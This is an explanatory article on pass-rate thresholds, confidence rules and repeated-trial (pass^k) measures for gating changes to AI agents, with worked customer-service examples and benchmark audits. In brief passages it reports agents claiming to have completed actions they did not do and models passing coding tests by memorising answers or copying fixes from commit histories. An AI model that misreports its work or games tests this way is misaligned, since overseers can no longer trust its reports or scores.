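# Pass-Rate Thresholds and Reliability Rules for Accepting Changes to AI Systems

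## What an acceptance gate decides and what evidence it uses

An acceptance gate is a rule for deciding, from test results, whether to put a proposed change to an AI system into use. Programmers have long run automatic tests before adding new code to a product, and acceptance gates apply this practice to systems built on large language models. Ordinary software usually gives the same answer to the same test, but an AI system can pass a test and later fail it when nothing has changed, so whoever sets a gate has to work with results that can vary between runs.

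A hypothetical company has a customer-service agent that handles refunds, cancellations and complaints. The agent passes 180 of the company's 200 test tasks. An engineer then rewrites the prompt, the standing instructions that the language model reads before each conversation, and the agent passes 184. Companies routinely have to decide whether a new prompt like this should replace the old one.

The version now in use is called the incumbent, and the changed version is the candidate. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, defines a gate as a mathematical function that takes both versions and a batch of tasks and returns either "accept" or "reject". The output doesn't include a degree of confidence, so a change that barely passed on weak evidence is deployed just as fully as one that passed easily.

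An agent consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, notes and code around the model. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, define it, the harness leaves the model's parameters alone and governs how the model observes a task, takes actions and checks its work. The engineer in the example has changed one piece of the harness and nothing else. (The "evaluation harness", the machinery that runs the tests, is a separate thing with a confusingly similar name.)

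A trial is one run of the agent on one task, and a grader marks it as a pass or a failure. The grader may be code, another model or a person, according to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. For a refund task, code can check the database for the payment while a second model rates the agent's tone. The guide advises grading the outcome, since an agent can say it booked a flight when no reservation exists. The pass rate is the share of single trials that succeed, averaged over tasks. Here, the incumbent's pass rate is 90% and the candidate's is 92%.

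Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A gate with a 60% threshold would have rejected the model on its initial score, largely because of problems with the test and harness.

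### What passes through a gate

Prompt edits can look harmless, as in an illustrative example from Anthropic's training material. At an insurer, the instructions for a coding agent include a line against logging the full contents of requests and responses. Someone cuts the line to keep the file under a page, which seems safe because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. In the test, the agent logs a whole response, including a customer's name and phone number in an untagged free-text field. One of the five checks fails, so the edit does not go in. The same test suite runs on changes to the agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and hooks (scripts that run at set moments), and it should also run on new or altered tools.

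Other changes, such as fine-tuning (training an existing model further), alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) describes a gate under which a newly trained model replaces the old one only if the new model meets the target, keeps any losses within set limits and has no hard failure.

A company that rents its model also faces changes it did not propose. The provider may retire a model and offer a successor, which the company can test like any other candidate. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, point out that the software build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time while its name stays the same. Such a change bypasses the gate unless the company also runs its tests on a schedule, as the insurer in Anthropic's example does every night.

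Finally, some agents propose changes to themselves. In *Self-Harness*, a model suggests edits to its own harness based on failure patterns in its trials, and a fixed rule accepts or rejects each edit. The agent cannot change the model's weights or the grader. The rule only compares pass counts, and Zhang and colleagues concede that higher-stakes edits would need a stronger gate. Because a self-improving agent proposes edits repeatedly, a gate's mistakes can accumulate.

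### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a small difference in the tokens drawn can lead to a different action. Given the same message, a customer-support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend a human colleague in a third.

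Engineers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ. A provider's server handles many users' requests in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order gives a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token. Runs can also differ because databases change, searches return different documents, or services time out.

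Scores vary enough between repeated runs to matter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in another that should have matched it.

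The instability is concentrated in some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The customer-service agent's 180 passes are probably a similar mix of tasks it passes reliably and borderline tasks it could fail on another run. Four extra passes could easily come from the borderline tasks.

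Differences in hardware can also distort a comparison between two versions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on the same tasks when engineers lifted the limits on computing resources. Repeating the trials does not correct for this if the current version always runs on the smaller machine. Both versions should run under the same conditions, preferably at the same time, because Anthropic has also observed, though not formally measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day.

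### How precise a pass rate is

The usual measure of the uncertainty in a pass rate is its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks with a pass-or-fail result, where p is the measured pass rate and n the number of tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the incumbent, p is 0.9 and n is 200, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the evidence is compatible with a true pass rate from about 86% to 94%. The candidate's 92% is within that range and also has sampling error.

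Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks, so the 2.1-point standard error reflects both which tasks happened to be in the suite and chance variation in the agent's results on them. An agent that always passed the same 180 tasks and always failed the same 20 would score exactly 90% on every run, but the standard error would still be 2.1 points because another 200 customers would bring a different share of hard problems. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, one agent averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a larger figure, 2.1 points, for that pass rate on 500 tasks because it also includes variation from task selection.

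So running the same tasks again helps only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding tasks reduces both sources of variance, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the 2.1 points would take 800 tasks.

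The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the company wrote 20 complaints and reworded each ten times, the resulting 200 tasks provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would. Miller found that accounting for dependence between questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

### The two errors and the cost of testing

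A gate can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or that breaks a stated requirement. False rejection means rejecting a candidate that is better or that meets the requirement.

Suppose the new customer-service prompt makes no difference. If the company adopts whichever version scores higher, it will adopt the new one a little less than half the time, because the scores occasionally tie. That mistake does little harm. Accepting the insurer's shortened instruction file would have been much worse, because it would have put customers' phone numbers into log files.

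False rejection gets less attention than false acceptance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times for each pairing of agent and model. Moving to a larger model raised the average result by far more than chance could explain. Yet a team that tested each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller model do better and rejecting a real upgrade.

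A false rejection loses an improvement and can also leave a safety problem in place. For example, if the rejected prompt would have stopped the agent from sending refunds to the wrong account, the agent will keep sending them there. It is therefore a mistake to treat keeping the incumbent as the safe choice by default.

With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule generally produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Reducing both takes more or better evidence, so the cost of testing matters too. One pass of one agent through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a suite with longer tasks cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model. A development cycle can involve dozens of such passes. Cost also depends on the harness; in one comparison, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the cost of the same job on the same model at $0.08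 through one agent and $1.86 through another. If each customer-service trial cost a dollar, testing a single rewording by running both prompts would cost $400 on 200 tasks and $1,600 on 800 tasks.

The expense of testing has to be weighed against the time teams lose without tests. Anthropic claims in its January guide that when a stronger model comes out, teams with a test suite can upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of checking. The claim is plausible, though it rests on the company's account of its own and its customers' experience, not on a measurement.

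### Suites for new ability and suites for regression

How to interpret a pass rate depends on the suite's purpose. Anthropic distinguishes capability suites, which test whether an agent can do new things, from regression suites, which test whether it can still do what it did before. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, because tasks the agent already handles leave no room for improvement. A regression suite should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something has broken. Once an agent reliably passes a group of capability tasks, the team can keep them as regression tests.

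Combining routine and hard tasks into one pass rate can hide a decline on the routine ones. Suppose the company's 200 tasks consist of 150 routine ones and 50 hard ones. The incumbent passes 147 routine tasks and 33 hard ones, while the candidate passes 141 and 43. The total rises from 180 to 184, although the candidate passes six fewer routine tasks. That drop may be bad luck or the result of a broken cancellation procedure, but someone who saw only the overall pass rate of 92% wouldn't know to investigate it.

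The standard error also differs between the suites. On 200 tasks it is 3.5 points at a 50% pass rate and only 0.7 points at 99%, so a three-point drop is much stronger evidence of a real decline in a regression suite than in a hard capability suite.

A capability suite also can't show further improvement once a system scores 100%, though it can still detect a decline. A suite that tests the wrong kind of task can miss improvements too. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-step coding problems, while the model's gains were on longer tasks. Refining the gate's statistics would not have revealed those gains.

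### Three families of rule

Most gates combine rules from three families. A floor sets the lowest pass rate at which a candidate can be deployed, such as 90% of the 200 customer-service tasks. A repeated-trial rule requires a candidate to pass every one of several trials of the same task, so it tests consistency more than average skill. The probability of passing all k trials is written pass^k. A no-regression rule rejects a candidate that does worse than the incumbent on something that used to work. Papers disagree on how much worse is too much. *HarnessX* (2026) rejects an edit that breaks even one previously solved task. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns agents in credit processing, allows up to 0.5% of previously correct cases to go wrong, on the ground that run-to-run noise makes zero tolerance impossible to meet.

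## Setting a minimum success rate

A company can set a minimum success rate by calculating it from what failures cost, using the success rate of the people who do the job now, or starting from the current system's past results.

### Starting from the cost of a failure

Suppose the customer-service company spends $6 of staff time on each request that a person handles and $1 on each request that the agent handles. A botched request costs it another $50 on average in wrong refunds and lost customers. Each request the agent resolves therefore saves V = $6, and each one it botches loses L = $44, which is the $50 less the staff time saved. Every request also costs c = $1 to run. Per request, an agent with pass rate p earns

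pV − (1 − p)L − c

The break-even rate is the value of p at which this comes to zero:

p* = (L + c)/(V + L) = (44 + 1)/(6 + 44) = 90%

At a 92% success rate, the agent earns the company $1 per request, and at 88% it loses $1. The minimum success rate depends heavily on L, which is probably the figure the company knows least about. The minimum rises to 95% if L is $94 and drops to 81% if L is $20.

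L also depends on how often staff catch failures. The $44 could be an average in which staff catch half the failures, losing $4 on each, and nobody catches the other half, which lose $84 each. If staff caught nine failures in ten, the average loss would be $12 and the break-even rate would be 72%, so the company could safely use a much weaker agent.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the study's design sent low-confidence answers to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, however, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which answers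 were wrong.

A candidate with a lower pass rate can be worth adopting if fewer of its failures go undetected. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates how large the loss from an undetected failure must be for the change to pay. Suppose a candidate's completion rate is 2 percentage points lower, its rate of undetected failures is 3 percentage points lower, and it costs 10 cents more per request. If a completed request is worth $6, the change pays once an undetected failure costs more than (0.10 + 0.02 × 6)/0.03, or about $7.33. A rule based only on a minimum pass rate could reject this candidate.

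People in the same company may also disagree about V and L. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models workers who hand tasks to AI, with separate success values and failure losses for the worker and the institution. A support manager whose budget covers staff time but not refunds would set a floor well below 90%.

The break-even rate compares the agent with having no agent, so it can mislead when a poor agent is already in use. Suppose the current agent's true success rate is 85%, which loses the company $2.50 a request. Rejecting an 88% candidate for falling below the minimum would leave the company with the worse agent. The company should either switch to the candidate or go back to human staff.

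### Starting from human performance

The calculation above assumes that staff never botch a request. If they botch 4% of requests at $50 each, mistakes add an average of $2 to the cost of each request handled by staff, and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 86%. In general, the agent's success rate can be below the human rate by up to the saving in running costs per request divided by the cost of a botched request, which here is $5/$50, or ten percentage points. Requiring the agent to match the human rate of 96% is therefore stricter than the costs justify, although a company may still want that minimum if it has promised customers the same standard of service.

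To use a human floor, the company needs to measure the human success rate, ideally by having staff do the same tasks under the same grader. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead has experts judge the AI's answers on pilot tasks by the standards they apply to their own work, and uses those judgments to decide which kinds of answer can go out without review. This applies a human standard to each answer but doesn't measure the human success rate, since experts don't always meet their own standards. A company could estimate that rate by mixing staff answers in with the agent's and hiding from the experts who wrote which.

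Human performance also limits what review can achieve. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correctly resolve 90% of the cases they received. Under that assumption, no combination of agent and clinician in the study could exceed 90%, however many cases went to review. Even an 85% target required sending more than 90% of cases to a clinician.

### Starting from the incumbent's record

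Basing the floor on past results requires the least new information. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for a company's internal AI marketing assistant. The assistant had been passing about 92–95% of test cases, and Maiorano set the floor at 80% so that ordinary variation and new, harder tests would not block releases. The gate also had separate floors for safety, citing evidence and keeping track of a conversation, plus a limit on response time. A build that narrowly missed any of these thresholds went to engineers for inspection, and one that fell below 70% of a threshold was rejected outright.

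Over 38 test runs, the gate flagged two builds as severe failures. Both had stopped citing evidence properly, and Maiorano found that without the evidence floor, the gate would have released them. The 80% success floor caught neither because the faults did not lower the success rate enough to trigger it, though it may have been useful protection against a complete breakdown.

### What a 90% floor accepts and rejects

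The gate compares the threshold with a measured score, which can differ from the agent's true pass rate. Suppose the company accepts any candidate that passes at least 180 of 200 tasks. By the exact binomial distribution, an agent with a true pass rate of 88% has a 23% chance of being accepted, and one at exactly 90% has a 56% chance. An agent with a true rate of 92% has a 12% chance of being rejected.

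The company can demand stronger evidence by requiring 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above 90%. To do this, it calculates a lower confidence bound from the score and compares it with the 90% floor. The exact version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the true pass rate at which a score at least this good would occur 5% of the time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the bound for k passes in n trials as the 5th percentile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. For 180 passes in 200 trials, the bound is just under 86%.

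The company needs 188 passes for the bound to exceed 90%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 90% would get 187 or more passes 5.7% of the time, which is slightly too often, and 188 or more 3.2% of the time. This rule almost never accepts the 88% agent, but it rejects the 92% agent 82% of the time. An agent needs a true rate of about 95% to be accepted four times in five.

The next table shows how both errors change with the number of tasks.

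| Tasks | Rule | Passes required | 88% agent accepted | 92% agent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Score of 90% | 45 | 44% | 21% |
| 50 | 95% confidence | 49 | 1% | 92% |
| 200 | Score of 90% | 180 | 23% | 12% |
| 200 | 95% confidence | 188 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 800 | Score of 90% | 720 | 4% | 2% |
| 800 | 95% confidence | 735 | under 0.1% | 42% |

With the plain floor, more tasks reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. With the confidence rule, false acceptances are already rare, so more tasks mainly help good agents pass. The 92% agent needs about 1,350 tasks to pass this rule four times in five. At a dollar a trial, that is a lot of money to spend on accepting an agent two points above the floor.

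*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that anyone describing a gate should report both error rates, because a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. Both errors matter in the customer-service example. If candidates are equally likely to be 88% or 92% agents, and staff handle the requests whenever the gate rejects a candidate, the plain 200-task floor earns the company more than three times as much as the confidence rule. If nine candidates in ten are 88% agents, the plain floor loses money on average and the confidence rule makes a little. The company should therefore choose between the rules based on how good its candidates usually are and what each error costs, since the 95% figure is only a convention.

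Chatrath and colleagues used a confidence rule in their clinical study. They chose each agent's review threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. With clinicians reviewing 10.9% of its answers, the agent GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% against the 76% target, but its lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. It would have needed clinicians to review 32% to qualify. The team had expected such shortfalls, so they aimed five points above the target when choosing thresholds. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of set-ups qualified with that margin and 46% without it.

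Another option is to send uncertain cases to a person. The gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves agents that score at least 95%, blocks those that score below 80%, and requires a senior operator's approval for the rest. On a 200-task test, an agent with a true success rate of 92% would go to the operator about 93% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 88% would go nearly every time. The decision benefits from the operator's ability to read the individual failures, but the two thresholds do almost nothing to distinguish these two agents.

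All these figures assume 200 independent tasks, not a few tasks run many times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Counting the 400 attempts as separate tasks reduced the standard error from 7.3 percentage points to 2.5. A company that made this mistake could wrongly conclude that it had cleared a confidence floor.

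### What an average hides

A floor on the average lets good results on common requests make up for bad results on rare ones. Suppose 4% of requests, or 8 of the 200 tasks, are cancellations, and a prompt edit cuts the agent's success on them from 98% to 50%. The overall rate falls by 0.04 × 48, or about 1.9 points. An agent that drops from 92% to about 90.1% still clears the plain floor more than half the time, although it now mishandles half of cancellations.

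The company can set a separate floor for cancellations, but with only eight tasks, a 90% floor would require all eight passes, since seven out of eight is 87.5%. An undamaged agent would miss that floor 15% of the time. Requiring six passes is better because it almost never blocks the undamaged agent and catches the damaged one 86% of the time. With 40 cancellation tasks and a floor of 36 passes, the chances of blocking the undamaged agent and of accepting the damaged one both fall well below 1%. If the company adds these tasks, it should still count cancellations as 4% of the overall score so that the average reflects what customers ask for.

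When many small groups each have their own floor, a good agent will often miss one by chance. If the company has ten groups of eight tasks and requires 90% in each, an agent with a true rate of 98% in every group will fail at least one floor 80% of the time. It makes more sense to set separate floors only for groups where a decline would do real harm, and to write enough tasks to measure those groups reliably.

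An average pass rate can hide large differences between settings and between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training in five business settings, with about 100 tasks in each. The average pass rate rose by 14.5 points in banking support but by only 3.9 in retail. Even in banking, the observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks and rose on 69. Only 46 of the banking tasks had changes, up or down, large enough to distinguish from run-to-run variation. A minimum pass rate for each task would therefore react mostly to chance unless the company ran each task many times.

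Averages also count all failures equally. If one kind of failure is intolerable, such as revealing a customer's bank details, the company needs a zero-tolerance rule for it instead of a pass-rate floor.

### Why a fixed floor misses slow decline

The further the current version is above the floor, the more performance can deteriorate before the gate blocks a release. Under an 80% floor like Maiorano's, an agent that starts at 94% and loses one point with each release is at 85% after nine releases. It then fails two and a half times as often as it did at the start, but would still pass a 200-task test 98% of the time. Engineers looking at any one release could not distinguish the one-point drop from noise.

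A changing test suite makes the decline harder to see. In Maiorano's study, the success rate drifted down as the suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, which Maiorano attributes to harder questions. This is reasonable, but the success rate alone can't show whether the questions got harder or the agent got worse. Running an old version of the agent on the new questions would show which it was.

A floor that moves with the agent's score can still end up too low or too high. If the company sets the floor three points below the last release's score, the floor drops as the agent gets worse. If it uses the best score so far, lucky results push the floor too high. A 92% agent tested on ten fresh sets of 200 tasks will score about 95% on its best set, and a floor based on that result would block many candidates that are just as good as the incumbent. It is sounder to average several runs of one saved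 reference version, subtract a fixed allowance, and raise the floor only after a confirmed improvement. The company can also test the candidate directly against the incumbent on the same tasks, which usually detects small losses better.

### Faulty tasks and the highest reachable score

A minimum success rate can also be out of reach because some of the tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software-repair tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

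In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task was to write a program that reads Python type hints, but the tests failed any solution without a function named get_annotation, even if it solved the problem. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

If correct solutions always fail those 82 tasks, the highest score an agent can earn through skill alone is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. To meet an 80% floor, it would have to solve almost 96% of the other 418 tasks. Only an agent that somehow knew the hidden requirements could meet a 90% floor.

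GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in this test that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorised the required parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task wording from memory. A high minimum success rate on this test could therefore favour a model that had memorised the answers over one that was better at programming but had not memorised them.

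OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human checks found 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models had already reached 80.3%, which is above the 70% maximum that would apply if no model could pass a broken task.

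This is partly because some faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even without those tasks in the engineers' count, the maximum is only about 75%. Copying may explain some of the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

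Before setting a minimum success rate, a company should check that a known correct solution to each task passes. It should also inspect samples of both the agent's successes and its failures. If engineers look only at failures, they will remove the tasks that are unfairly hard but keep those that are too easy, and the agent's score will rise even though the agent has not improved.

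## Requiring success on every repeated trial

An agent with a 90% pass rate might always succeed on nine kinds of request and always fail on the tenth, or it might fail on any request one time in ten. Both agents would meet the same pass-rate threshold, but a customer who sends the same refund request every week would get consistent results only from the first. A repeated-trial rule distinguishes them because it gives full credit only for success on every trial.

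### Where the rule comes from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure behind this rule, along with 165 test tasks for customer-service agents, 115 at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each trial, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent talks to the customer and edits the company's database. The trial passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. Every trial of a task starts with the same instructions and database, so the results differ only because the two models produce different text.

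Researchers who test code-writing models already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programming because a developer can generate ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed a different measure because a company can't do the same with actions such as refunds. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Both measures equal the ordinary pass rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k tends to rise and pass^k tends to fall. In the 2024 tests, the best agent ran on GPT-4o and passed about 61% of single trials on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

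### Estimating pass^k from a few trials

If an agent passes a task with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of k passes in a row is p^k. The company doesn't know p, though. It only knows that the agent passed c of n trials. Yao and colleagues consider every possible set of k trials out of the n and take the share of those sets that contain no failure:

pass^k estimate = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

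Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. The estimate for the whole suite is the average of the estimates for each task.

Suppose the agent passes a refund task in seven of eight trials, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials from eight, and 35 of them leave out the failed trial, so the estimate is 35/70, or 0.50. Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power gives (7/8)^4, or 0.59.

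Milletarì and Kundu show that estimating pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed, by raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives too high an answer on average, while counting the share of k-trial sets in which every trial passed gives the right answer on average. The graph of p^k, where p is the pass rate, curves upward, so overestimating p raises the answer more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a task with a true pass rate of 90%, pass^4 is 66%. Over many tests of eight trials each, the counting method averages 66% and the power method averages 71%.

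An estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong for one task, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on testing information-retrieval agents, describes an agent that passes eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper treats as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight straight passes. With ten trials and a k of 8, the estimate for a task can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. This agent would score 0% about a third of the time and 100% about a tenth of the time. Averaging over 200 tasks smooths out these errors, but the estimate for any single task is too noisy to rely on.

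### Why the average pass rate is not enough

Suppose the customer-service agent passes each of its 200 tasks 90% of the time. Its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Another agent always passes 180 of the tasks and always fails the other 20. Its average pass rate is also 90%, but its pass^4 is still 90% because repeating a task never changes the result.

These two agents mark the limits of what is possible. For any set of tasks with an average pass rate of m, and independent trials,

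m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m

The upper limit holds because an agent can't be more likely to pass a task k times than to pass it once. The lower limit holds because p^k curves upward, so the average of the kth powers is higher when pass rates differ more between tasks. For k = 2, pass^2 is exactly m² plus the variance of the pass rates across tasks. In the example with 180 easy tasks and 20 impossible ones, that is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

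A company therefore can't calculate pass^k from a published pass rate, so it needs to keep its own results for each task. The size of the drop from m to pass^k also helps engineers see how failures are distributed. If an agent's score falls from 90% to 66%, its failures are scattered across the suite, but if the score stays at 90%, they are concentrated in a few tasks that an engineer can review in an afternoon.

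### Trials that share conditions

The formula p^k assumes that trials of a task are independent, but tests often violate this assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's run as a chain of random steps, lists independence among its assumptions, and Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent trials to future work.

Shared conditions between trials raise the measured pass^k from p^k towards p, just as differences between tasks do. Suppose a refund task fails whenever the payment service is down, which happens one hour in ten. If the company runs four trials within the same hour, they all pass or all fail, so pass^4 averages 90% over many such tests. But a customer who asks for a refund on four different days has only a 66% chance of four successes.

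The higher figure is correct for a clerk who enters four refunds in one hour, because all four requests share the same working or broken service. If customers' requests are spread over weeks, the company should spread its trials over different times and servers.

Trials can also interfere with each other. If the agent refunds an order in the first trial and nobody resets the test database, the next trial fails because there is nothing left to refund. In that case pass^k can drop below p^k, even to zero, although the agent does nothing wrong.

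Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested how much agents' consistency depends on identical conditions. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates an ordinary desktop computer. Each agent first did every task three times on the same desktop. The researchers then replaced two of the three runs with runs on desktops that had cosmetic differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, while its pass^3, the share of tasks it passed on all three runs, fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed. Since real users' screens and wording vary, a company that repeats identical trials may overestimate how consistent its agent will be.

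### What repeated runs have found

Several studies from 2026 measured both single-trial and repeated success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass^5 from their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The last column of the table gives the pass^k that each agent would have if all tasks were equally hard for it.

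| Agent | Test | k | Pass rate | pass^k | pass^k if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Airline service | 5 | 29.6% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Software repair | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Software repair | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Desktop tasks | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | Desktop tasks | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
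| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Desktop tasks | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |

Every agent's pass^k is far above the equal-difficulty figure, so most failures cluster in particular tasks. But every agent also passes a substantial group of tasks only some of the time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten attempts at each desktop task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results varied between runs on about 42%. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the levels in the table are out of date, but it is still necessary to measure task by task.

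Reddy and colleagues report pass^k values of 29.6%, 16.8%, 11.6%, 9.2% and 8.0% for k from 1 to 5. Because the agent tried each task five times, these figures can be used to work out how many tasks it passed once, twice and so on. The same calculation works for a second version of the agent, to which the researchers added four checks written in ordinary code. The checks block actions that break the airline's rules, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible.

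| Trials passed out of five | Tasks without the checks | Tasks with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 | 21 | 19 |

The checks raised the pass rate by 12.4 points, to 42.0%, and pass^5 by 18 points, to 26.0%. The number of tasks the agent never passed hardly changed, so most of the gain came from passing the other tasks more consistently. Under a gate based on pass@5, the improvement would have looked small, from 58% to 62%. The team tested the checks on the same tasks it had used to develop them, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

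Training can have a similar effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared a fine-tuned model with its original. The gain in pass@5 was too small to distinguish from chance, and their pass@20 scores were nearly equal, but the fine-tuned model had a higher pass^k. It had mostly become more reliable on tasks that the original already solved some of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero is a less dependable remedy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three smaller models and also removed the rounding differences that come from batching. Pass^3 rose by about five points for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model, whose pass rate also fell. All three still failed some tasks they had passed in another run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview with a simple harness solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. A company that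 turns off the randomness to satisfy a repeated-trial rule could end up with a worse agent.

Some inconsistency comes from the tasks. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the desktop instructions to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. An agent that interprets a vague instruction differently each time will pass only when its interpretation matches what the grader checks. Engineers should read the tasks with mixed results before they attribute the inconsistency to the agent. They should still keep some vague instructions in the suite, because the agent needs to handle real customers, who are often vague.

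### Choosing k and the threshold

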